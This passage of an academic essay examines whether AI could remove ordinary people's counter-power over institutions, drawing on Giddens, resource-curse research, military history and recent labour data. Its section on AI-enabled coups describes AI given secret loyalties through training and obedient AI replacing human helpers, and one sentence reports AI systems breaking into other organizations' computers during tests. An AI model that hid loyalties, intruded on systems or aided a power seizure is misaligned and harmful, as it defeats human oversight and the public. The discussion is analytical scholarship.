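In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that depended more on fuel exports were less democratic five years later than their income, religion and earlier form of government would predict. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale of democracy. That is a substantial loss, but many countries without oil are much further than that from democracy.

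Ross found some support for several explanations. Oil governments can keep taxes low, so fewer people demand a say in how the government spends their money. They can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for larger security forces. Oil may also make a country rich without the education and new occupations that usually come with wealth and help people organize. Only the tax explanation is directly about whether a government needs something from its citizens, and Ross's estimate combines that effect with the others.

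Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They pointed out that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, so researchers who compare countries may attribute the effects of other differences to oil. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether each became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on oil or minerals. They also compared each country's path with those of similar countries that lacked such resources. They found that resources did not tend to promote dictatorship in the long run. If anything, greater reliance on resources was associated with slightly more democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when oil already provided most of its government's revenue.

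Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo had averaged over two very different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry and prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, letting the effect of oil change over time, and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980 but not before. This fits an explanation based on need, because oil can replace taxes only if the government gets the money.

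Two other studies from the same year had broadly similar results. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark found that reliance on natural resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on existing democracies. Norway, which had free elections long before it found oil, is the usual example. Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, though it varied considerably by region.

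Menaldo later objected, in *The Institutions Curse* (2016), that causation may run the other way, because rulers of weak states can't collect taxes and so look harder for oil. In 2019, Traviss Cassidy tried to avoid this problem by using geology. Oil forms in certain kinds of sedimentary basin, and no ruler chooses whether his country lies on one. Cassidy compared countries by how much of this geology they had and found that oil impeded democracy by more than ordinary comparisons suggest. His method assumes that the basins affect politics only through oil, which is hard to prove.

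On balance, the evidence suggests that oil has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is and how much of it comes from low taxes. The effect also seems to depend on whether people had political rights before the oil money arrived.

Even an oil state needs some people's work. Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal once gave miners, railwaymen and dockers great political power because so many of them handled it and could stop it at a few narrow points. Oil needs fewer workers and flows through pipes, which left the Shah of Iran dependent on fewer people. But in the fall of 1978, oil workers went on strike against him and cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to about one and a half million. The following February, the army's leaders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy fell.

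The small Gulf monarchies have gone further by hiring foreigners, whom they can deport for striking. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of Qatar's population, but the government has still treated its own citizens generously, with free health care and well-paid public jobs. Kuwait's citizens also had an elected parliament that often obstructed the government, but in 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. Kuwaitis kept their benefits, so, like the dismissed shoe workers with a pension for life, they could be comfortable while having much less say.

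### Armies that need fewer men

Governments have also needed people to fight. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of their members serve in the army, because rulers have to reward the people they arm. As Shaw notes, Giddens also emphasized the link between military duty and citizens' rights.

How many soldiers rulers want depends partly on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses data on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railroads did more to enlarge these armies than the French Revolution did, because they allowed a state to move and feed enormous forces. Historians have often traced the mass army to the Revolution, but the paper finds little evidence that it permanently raised the share of people in uniform. In the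 late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made enormous forces less useful, and armies shrank. Governments thus needed millions of ordinary men as soldiers for only about a century.

Most men in Europe also got the vote during that century. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun," and Sweden gave most men the vote in 1909, eight years after it introduced modern conscription. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over twenty-one and to many women over thirty. Parliament clearly had military service in mind, since it let men who had served in the war vote from nineteen and took the vote from many conscientious objectors for five years.

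But conscription often came without political equality. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814 and still gave the rich far more voting power than the poor until 1918. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until a revolution forced the tsar to accept one. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without intending to send them to war. Adam Przeworski studied suffrage extensions around the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) and concluded that governments mostly gave poorer men the vote in response to unrest. Military service and unrest are hard to separate as causes in 1918, because returning soldiers knew how to use rifles and had heard about the revolution in Russia.

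The evidence on taxes is stronger. In a 2012 study of inheritance taxes in nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000, Scheve and Stasavage found that countries taxed large fortunes much more heavily after mobilizing for mass warfare, while extending the vote made little difference. Income taxes followed a similar pattern in the United States, where the top rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think that ideas of fairness explain much of this. Many people thought that if the state conscripted poor men's sons, it should also conscript rich men's money. Rulers' need for soldiers may therefore have raised taxes on the rich partly by giving everyone else a good argument for them.

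Wars probably also encouraged welfare states, though how much is hard to say. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in the 1950s that governments took more interest in ordinary people's health once they needed those people as soldiers, and later as workers and civilians under bombardment. Britain's plans for national insurance and a health service became very popular during the Second World War. But Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, built a more generous welfare state than Britain did. Wars also left governments with widows and disabled veterans to support, and with higher taxes to pay for that support, so gratitude for soldiers' service or fear of the soldiers may not be the full explanation.

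Several governments stopped needing mass armies and did not take the vote away from the men they no longer called up. The United States ended the draft in 1973, France ended conscription in 2001, and Germany suspended it in 2011. Social spending in rich countries rose from about 15 percent of national income in 1980 to about 20 percent in 2019. But top tax rates fell sharply. In the United States, the top rate went from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. Voting and welfare seem to have held up better after mass armies ended than the willingness to tax the rich. These governments still needed people's taxes and work, though, so we can't infer from their record how a government would treat citizens it didn't need at all.

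Giddens doubted that the dialectic of control applied to military power. He thought factory workers had gained some control over their employers through their role in industrial production, but he saw no comparable group with a hold over military power. Shaw quotes him as finding no plausible "dialectical counterpart" to its growth, and he expected peace movements to have only limited effects. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that all forms of dependence give subordinates some resources, unless those resources can be very small. Shaw adds that states preparing for nuclear war, unlike those that fought the world wars, no longer had to mobilize whole populations to fight and produce.

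### Surveillance with fewer people

Giddens's political argument depends on the unstated assumption that surveillance and administration need the participation of many people. In 1985 he had little reason to doubt this. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and perhaps 180,000 informers, together roughly one in sixty East Germans. People had to open the letters, type the reports and go to the archive, and they might be lazy, sympathetic to a suspect or worried about what the neighbors would think.

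But surveillance can grow while the number of people who carry it out shrinks. In *The Electronic Eye*, a 1990s book on surveillance, Lyon reports that the sociologist Gary Marx found that newer police methods in the United States were capital-intensive rather than labor-intensive. They were also hard to notice and did not require the consent of the people they monitored. An electronic tag, for example, let the authorities track an offender at home without stationing an officer at the door.

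Lyon also describes a pulp mill that the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied. Its computers recorded the whole operation every five seconds. After a small explosion early one morning, managers could use the records to work out whether the equipment had failed, someone had made a bad decision or an operator had been sleepy. They would once have had to ask the night shift, who could have covered for a tired colleague. Zuboff wrote that such systems could secure compliance "without the messy conflict-prone exertions of reciprocal relations," whereas Giddens expected surveillance to multiply those relations.

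The mill's managers still needed operators to make pulp, so the operators kept some power over them. A state that wants only information may need much less from the people it watches. The Stasi had to find someone willing to report whom a suspect met and when. A phone company's billing records can supply much of this information without an informer, and a customer who wants to withhold it has to stop using the phone.

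## The argument that AI ends humanity's counter-power

Informers whom phone records replace, like stitchers whom machines replace, may still have a hold over some other superior. But some writers on AI expect machines to take over people's part in nearly every institution, which would leave counter-power with nowhere to move. Their argument has four premises:

1. Institutions serve people largely because they need people's labor and cooperation.
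2. AI can supply that labor and cooperation.
3. Competition will make institutions use AI in place of people.
4. Nothing else that people have makes up for the loss.

The conclusion is that people will lose effective influence over the institutions they live under. They would keep only minimal counter-power. For example, a dismissed stitcher could still delay a delivery truck for a minute.

The first three premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Giddens argued that subordinates have counter-power because their superiors need them, but subordinates who are no longer needed could still have counter-power from other sources. The fourth premise has to rule out all of these, including votes, property, law, sympathy and the ability to do damage, so it is a very strong claim.

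In *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite Giddens's *The Constitution of Society* in support of the first premise. They write that governments respond to people because people are the main drivers of economic and social progress. Giddens doesn't argue this. His claim about dependence in that book concerns what subordinates can do to their superiors, in families as well as economies, and he spends much of a later chapter attacking theories that treat history as an ascent through stages. He came closer a year later in *The Nation-State and Violence*, where he argued that governments that supervise people closely need their cooperation. But that argument is about compliance, and a tax clerk can obstruct a government whether or not the economy is growing.

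The first premise therefore has to rest on other evidence, which is mixed. Farmers in Sedaka stopped providing meals and advances soon after they stopped needing threshers, but governments that gave up mass armies let their former conscripts keep the vote.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which cites Giddens only for the more modest claim that people influence the large social systems that shape their future. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think people keep it aligned both explicitly and implicitly. People do so explicitly when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They do so implicitly by doing the work and making the decisions, since a system that starved them or drove them mad would stop running. Kulveit and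 colleagues think the implicit way may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI replaced human labor, some of the explicit ways of influencing a system would fail along with the implicit ones. A strike, for example, is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers.

The paper's economic example is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages and therefore much of their influence over what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but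 somebody still has to decide which sums to do, whereas AI may be able to do both.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In the second, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Some things might still be cheap, so a family could have unlimited entertainment but be unable to afford a house.

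They expect competition to push firms toward either outcome. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers must pay people a minimum wage and contribute to their social security, but they have few such obligations for AI. A firm that has people check every decision may lose to one that does not. Even the expectation of automation can reduce the number of skilled people, since a student has less reason to spend six years learning a job that may not exist, and an employer has less reason to train her. This shortage makes AI more attractive.

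The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read, a creed could survive without healthy believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so text about it became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave similarly.

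Sydney did little damage. This part of the paper is also the furthest from Giddens. People can't bargain with a creed, because it isn't an agent seeking their compliance. Any power relation would be with whoever runs the systems that spread the creed.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state resembles Giddens's and Sharp's. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and AI could reduce their need for all three. It could also help the police stop a protest before it begins, which would weaken the threat of revolt. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Voters would find it hard to judge the result.

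One objection is that one system can correct another, as when voters tax companies that have stopped hiring. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence can just as easily run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also think a correction may only move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but citizens who used to fund the government now live on its payments. In Emerson's terms, they depend more on the government and it depends less on them, and both changes increase the government's power.

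This doesn't yet explain why losses would spread faster than corrections. If the links between the economy, culture and the state are neutral, as Kulveit and colleagues maintain, people who still have influence in one could use it to recover influence in another. They are pessimistic because firms, governments and individuals all gain something from adopting AI, so the pressure is in the same direction everywhere. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

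The paper also claims that the loss could be permanent, which is harder to show than the loss itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to take them back and a replacement for the AI. Showing that the loss is permanent requires explaining how people would lose those options too.

### The intelligence curse

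Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on the motives of those in charge. They think states and corporations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect whether those in power stay there, through votes or threats. For example, a software company does its employees' laundry because it fears they will leave for a competitor.

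Drago and Laine describe how a large company might lose that fear. In their example, a manager in 2030 can pay $10,000 a year for an AI system that works faster and better than any junior analyst. At first the company keeps its analysts but hires fewer new ones. In the next recession it lays off the juniors, and as the systems improve it needs fewer managers. Eventually the board may decide that an AI system would run the company better than its executives, a step Drago and Laine admit is speculative. At each stage, a company that refuses to take the next step risks losing business to competitors that take it.

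They also think AI would change what money can do. An investor with a hundred million dollars still has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to recognize and sometimes unwilling to work for him. If AI systems had that talent, he could buy more copies of them instead. The rich would then no longer need gifted people without money, and that need has been an important source of counter-power in history.

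The argument takes its name from the "resource curse" of countries that live on oil or minerals. Oil seems to have helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, and Drago and Laine expect AI to have similar effects for similar reasons. Both industries need a lot of capital, are controlled by a few companies and governments, and produce income that does not come from ordinary people's work. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a share like oil's, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived. They think it would be worse than the resource curse, because AI does not run out and could replace the oil workers, clerks and soldiers whom even a Gulf monarch needs.

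Their own evidence shows that the curse is not automatic. They quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. The same autocrat had ruled each country for decades. (Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to list Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.)

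Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers see to their own survival. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, which gave him good reason to win people over. His government therefore provided Omanis with clinics and schools, even though it hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine's second reason to care about people was strong in Oman, despite the weakness of the first. Their argument that automating work leads to neglect therefore requires AI to weaken the second reason as well, for instance by putting down rebellions.

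Norway, already a well-run democracy when it found oil, escaped the curse. Drago and Laine rightly warn that few states are governed as well, but several countries likely to collect large sums from AI companies were also democracies long before there was AI to tax. For them, Norway may be a better comparison than Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable either.

### Seizing power without many helpers

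In both versions, people lose influence although nobody set out to take it from them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a deliberate version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed helpers, and the helpers could refuse. Kapp failed in 1920 partly because civil servants ignored his orders. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a few people might succeed without the cooperation of many others.

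Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three developments. A head of state or chief executive might replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally rather than to the law. Someone with access to an AI system's training might give it a secret loyalty, which could remain hidden after armies and ministries had begun to use it. Or a small group might have sole access to the most capable systems, which it could use to design weapons, break into computers and plan strategy. The group could then stage a military coup, build a force of its own, or win office legally and dismantle the checks on its power.

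This version of the argument assumes less than the others. One person's ambition is enough, without competition pushing every firm and ministry to automate, and most workers could keep their jobs. A country where bakers, nurses and teachers still had secure work could fall to a group that no longer needed human soldiers. But those workers could strike, as Berlin's did against Kapp, and a government that still needed bread and hospitals might have to give way. Coup leaders would be safest where AI had replaced both the people who carry out their orders and the workers who could strike.

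It also requires machines that can fight and guard buildings, which takes more than good software, and that will obey orders to do so. The gradual version requires neither. If developers had built the AI systems to refuse illegal orders, an army of them would be useless to a plotter, just as Xu Qinxian was to his superiors in Beijing when he refused theirs. But a developer can give thousands of copies the same instructions, so they might all refuse or all comply.

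### Measuring power by wages

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, tries to put numbers on the loss. He defines human economic power as people's share of all income from labor, counting what AI systems earn for their owners as labor income too:

Ph = whLh / (whLh + waLa)

Here wh is the human wage, Lh the share of work that people do, wa the price of AI work and La the share of work that AI does. The two shares add up to 1. Stiefenhofer then assumes that the human wage falls exponentially as AI does more of the work, while the price of AI work rises toward an upper limit:

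wh = w0e^(−λLa)

wa = w∞(1 − e^(−λLa))

The starting wage is w0, the upper limit is w∞, and λ determines how quickly both change. If w0 and w∞ are both 1 and λ is 3, people have all the economic power when they do all the work and none when AI does all of it. When AI does half of the work, the human wage has fallen to 0.22 and people have 22 percent of the power.

That final result is true by definition, because people who do no work earn no wages. (Stiefenhofer's calculation leaves them with a small remainder, which does not follow from his formula.) The fall in wages along the way is an assumption, though he says it follows from his model of production, a standard one that multiplies the contributions of labor, capital and AI. In such a model each contribution makes the others more valuable, so more AI raises the human wage, and a firm that dismisses half its workers raises the wage of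 the other half. Wages fall only because he also assumes that people's contribution shrinks to nothing.

By this measure, people also gain power as AI gets cheaper, even when their wages fall. Stiefenhofer expects the price of AI work to approach zero. If w∞ is 0.01 instead of 1, and everything else stays the same, people still do half the work, for a wage that has fallen by 78 percent. But they receive 97 percent of all labor income, because AI work costs next to nothing.

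Even with a corrected formula, a share of wages would be a poor measure of counter-power. If an employer cuts a worker's pay because he could buy a machine to replace her, she still receives all the labor income until he buys it, so her share doesn't fall. The one person a machine cannot run without may receive only a tiny share. Stiefenhofer's measure also leaves out income from property, control over companies, and votes, so by his definition a retired teacher who owns shares and votes in every election has no power.

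Stiefenhofer asks who would buy all the goods, a question the other versions also have to answer. He expects demand to collapse as wages disappear, so that firms produce more than ever but cannot sell it. If so, owners might still need people as customers. Drago and Laine reply that owners could produce for themselves and one another, trading land, energy and computing power to pursue their own goals, such as a colony on Mars. Their argument is stronger, because a baker who gives people money to buy his bread gets the money back but no longer has the bread. He may do this out of kindness or because the law requires it, but he doesn't need them as customers.

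### What AI had replaced by late 2026

The second premise is that AI can supply what institutions need from people. The best evidence on jobs so far covers young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll records of millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 11 percent since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown about 10 percent. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier.

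*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the summary published with the paper, adds that firms have reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and those who rely on knowledge gained through practice have done well. Base pay has changed much less than employment, so there is little sign yet that the threat of replacement has lowered the wages of people who have jobs, an effect one would expect from Leduc and Liu's model.

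It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, which makes junior staff more expensive to train, according to research cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although the graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

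Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they accounted for remote work and interest rates, and when they excluded technology companies. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses 2019 to 2025 data from one of those national surveys, the Current Population Survey, to compare how likely people were to have a job before and after 2022, by age and by whether AI could do much of the work in their occupation. For people of entry age in occupations where AI could do much of the work, the estimated change was an increase of about a tenth of a percentage point. This need not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and finds work in a hotel still counts as employed.

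A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) suggests why such people are easy to miss. In it, AI workers that cost 70 percent of the human wage apply for jobs alongside people in an economy that starts with 250 positions. Firms dismiss about 22 people, and 94 percent of these find work again at some point, so anyone who tracked only dismissed workers would conclude that nearly everyone had recovered. But about 12 fewer people have jobs at the end than would have had them without AI, because AI workers win many of the openings. Even if firms cannot dismiss anybody, 5 fewer people have jobs.

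*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so early figures may also exaggerate the long-run loss. A shortage of beginners could give other workers more power for a while. If law firms stop training junior lawyers, they will have few experienced ones in fifteen years, and those few will be hard to replace unless AI can do their work by then.

One might expect AI companies to replace their own staff first. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. In OpenAI's figures from the same month, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI systems completed successfully.

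Employees' power as a group depends on how much would get done if they all left at once, and neither company's figures settle that. An AI system that leads a quarter of the research might stop within a day without people to correct it, or people's interventions might be small enough that the company could soon learn to do without them. In mid-2026 the first seems much more likely. The evidence also covers only work at computers, so we can infer very little from it about whether AI can replace the soldiers and police officers whose obedience governments depend on.

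### Why human work might still be worth buying

Economists have an old argument that people would find work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 20 contracts or write 10 letters, while a person can check 1 contract or write 2 letters. The machine is better at both, but writing two letters takes it 12 minutes, in which it could have checked four contracts. A firm with more contracts than the machine has time to check therefore gains by having the person write the letters. She has a comparative advantage in letters, meaning that she gives up less other work than the machine does to write them.

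The reasoning is sound, and it shows that firms might still hire people even if AI does everything better. But it shows very little about what those people would earn. The firm will not pay her more than it would cost to have the machine write her letters. If machine time costs $50 an hour, her hour is worth at most $10. If the price falls to $1, her hour is worth at most 20 cents, and the firm may decide that instructing her and checking her spelling cost more than that.

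Machine time might stay expensive, because chips and electricity could remain scarce. That would keep her wage up, but businesses competing for energy and land could also raise the price of her food and rent. The economist Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine cite, thinks a huge supply of AI labor could drive human wages below what people need to live on, since AI systems don't need to eat. He guessed the chance of this was about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He did not put the chance by 2045 higher because he thought AI might keep making people's work more valuable.

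The letter writer's counter-power depends less on her wage than on what the firm would lose if she refused to work, which is the same twelve minutes of machine time. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed without giving them counter-power. If a million letter writers went on strike together, the firms would lose two hundred thousand hours of machine time. That might be serious while machines are scarce, but only a nuisance once they are cheap.

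### Tasks that only people can do

A more promising objection concerns tasks that AI cannot do at all. If machines did everything in a hospital except reassure frightened patients before surgery, and patients refused to go ahead without a person, a few dozen people could close the operating theaters by stopping work. They would have great bargaining power despite doing very little of the work, like the dozen workers who could repair the line in the shoe factory.

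Economic models support this up to a point. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce the pattern of one simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero. Wages rise at first, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as machines do the other tasks more cheaply. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. Drago and Laine mention another scenario, in which the fraction falls sharply and then levels off, and wages drop but later recover. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether some tasks remain beyond machines, and nobody knows that yet.

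Even if such tasks remain, they may not help most people. If millions of dismissed workers can comfort patients, they will have bargaining power only if they organize. If only a few people can do the task, they can stop production, but they may use that power to get rich rather than to help everyone else. In either case the hospital, like Nasmyth after his engineers' strikes, has a strong reason to look for a machine to replace them, if patients will accept it.

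Other tasks are closed to machines only because the law requires a human to do them. A court may require a human judge, and a pharmacy may need a human pharmacist's signature. Such rules can give people real power to stop things, and they still apply when AI improves. But a legislature can repeal them, so they protect people only as long as people have some influence over the legislature.

Drago and Laine consider a related objection, that people will always prefer human teachers. They reply that even if parents want human teachers, nobody will have a reason to fund the schools, because educated children will no longer bring in revenue. But parents who own property could pay for a teacher themselves, and parents who vote could make a government pay. The reply works only if parents have already lost both their money and their votes, which is what the argument is supposed to show.

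### Slow adoption and the people who build AI

Firms and governments often take decades to make full use of a new technology. Drago and Laine list several possible causes of delay, including regulation, skeptical managers, unions, high costs and weak competition. They expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work, and they think most firms will begin by hiring less rather than firing everyone.

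The argument does not depend on a date, so delay alone does not refute it. People may even find a slow loss harder to resist, because they will not all lose their jobs at once and protest together. But in the meantime, workers whose labor is still needed can demand a share in the company, and voters who still have influence can get laws passed that will be hard to repeal.

Delay also raises doubts about how strong competition is. A shoe factory that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, but a tax office cannot, and a country can keep human judges for a century without anyone taking over its courts. Where competition is strong, a government can sometimes reduce it by imposing the same rule on every firm, so that none loses business by obeying. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies lobby against such rules and that no government can impose them on its rivals. Their case is strongest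 for armies, because a country that kept human soldiers to preserve its citizens' influence might lose a war to one that did not. The third premise is much less certain for courts, schools and tax offices.

For now, AI companies need the people who build AI. In July 2026, some of their employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They were unusually well placed to be heard because experienced AI researchers are scarce, competitors would gladly hire them, and a company that lost many of them at once would fall behind. They could also speak for people who had no such leverage, much as Galtung's intermediaries would.

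Their employers did come round to the idea. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he agreed. By then AI systems from both companies had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, which gave the two executives other reasons to support the idea. They may also have held these views already, so their support doesn't show that the letter persuaded them. The letter shows that employees were willing to use their position, but not how much influence it gave them. If AI systems take over most of the research, the companies will have less to lose by ignoring another letter.

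## Who the superior is when all humanity is subordinate

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* knew whom they wanted to influence, because a handful of executives run their companies. If all humanity lost its counter-power, it would be less clear who had gained power over it. Giddens's claim is about a relation between two parties, and writers who expect AI to disempower people disagree about who the other party would be. It might be a few people who own or command AI, firms and states that nobody fully controls, or AI systems themselves.

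Humanity is also an odd subordinate. Giddens allows a group to be a party to a relation of power, but humanity, unlike a trade union, can't call a strike. It has no officers, no strike fund and nobody who could sign an agreement for it. In practice, "humanity" means a great many people, each with superiors of their own.

### A few people in command

Suppose twenty people own the AI systems that grow the food, staff the ministries and guard the roads. Everyone else may have lost effective counter-power, but humanity as a whole still has power because these twenty people hold it. They might have more than any ruler in history. Saying that humanity had lost control would be wrong, and it would benefit the twenty by drawing attention away from them.

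People at the top currently depend on others to comply, as Giddens observed of executives. A corporate president who orders a plant to close needs dozens of managers to carry out the order, and some of them may delay it, soften it or warn the town. Obedient AI would bring the president much closer to controlling the corporation's full power. That would be bad for everyone else, because the managers' freedom to resist the order also gives the town a chance to influence what happens.

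The dialectic of control would continue among the owners. If one controlled the chip factories and another the power stations, each would have something to withhold from the other. Other people might benefit from a rivalry between owners, as Native nations did from the rivalry between France and Britain, but only if one of the rivals wanted something those people could provide.

### Firms and states that nobody steers

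The owners might deny that they are in command. A board may automate because its competitors are, and its competitors may give the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in a similar way, without anybody planning it.

Hayward and Lukes, in *Nobody to Shoot?*, recall a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot a tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says that he would lose his job if he refused, and that another driver would soon take his place. His orders come from the bank, which has been told by the East to make the land show a profit or close. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he says. In the novel, one man on a tractor replaces twelve or fourteen families, so the farmer also has no leverage from withholding his labor.

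Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, and Steven Lukes, a sociologist, wrote their piece as a dialogue because they disagree about such cases. Lukes thinks that only agents have power. He argues that we call people powerful partly to hold them responsible for what they do or fail to do. In his view, agents can be organizations and need not intend the harm they cause, but they must be able to act otherwise. Lukes calls people powerless if their circumstances leave them only one course of action, since they merely pass on the effects of those circumstances.

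Hayward's main example is housing in older American cities. During the twentieth century, factories closed or moved away and many white middle-class families left for the suburbs, where they found better services and lower taxes. The cities lost tax revenue just as many Black Americans were arriving from the South in need of affordable homes. Most of the families who left meant no harm, and no single family could have prevented the result by staying. But laws and policies had encouraged them to go. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, for example, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2 percent of those mortgages went to Black buyers. Since people made these arrangements and could change them, Hayward counts the arrangements themselves as a source of power. She thinks that everyone who helps keep them going shares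 a political responsibility to change them, even if nobody is morally to blame.

Lukes worries that this excuses powerful people too easily. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. A sheriff in Michigan, Warren Evans, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending food, water and a rescue team. If a county sheriff could act, it is hard to believe that the federal government could not. The same suspicion is reasonable when the head of an AI company claims to have no choice because of competition.

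Giddens agrees with Hayward that domination is more than the decisions of individuals. One of Giddens's examples is also about segregation. Someone scatters five-pence and ten-pence pieces over a chessboard and moves each piece until at least half of its neighbors are the same kind. This rule only keeps each piece from being in a minority, but the board ends up sharply divided. Giddens writes that the result is "everyone's doing and no one's."

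Giddens's dialectic of control concerns agents who try to get other agents to comply. Nobody can bargain with a pattern on a chessboard, because the pattern doesn't want anything. In Steinbeck's scene, the farmer might have bargained with the bank if it had still needed his share of the crop. No single manager has to control the bank, as long as somebody there can offer terms. But nobody can make concessions on behalf of competition among banks. A strike might hurt every bank in the country, yet nobody could grant what the strikers want unless a legislature can bind all the banks at once.

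Hayward is therefore right that people can suffer from power that no identifiable agent holds. But people who want to use counter-power have to start from Lukes's question, because they need to find somebody who could act differently. With AI, this might be a government that can set rules for every company, but citizens would have counter-power over it only if it needed something from them, such as their votes.

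Giddens would not have been surprised that nobody is in control. He thought that people make history through their intentional actions, but that history as a whole keeps escaping their attempts to direct it. He also criticized Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, for underestimating how far the state can become a power independent of the rest of society. But such a state's officials have always been people, who could obstruct it from within.

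### Institutions without people

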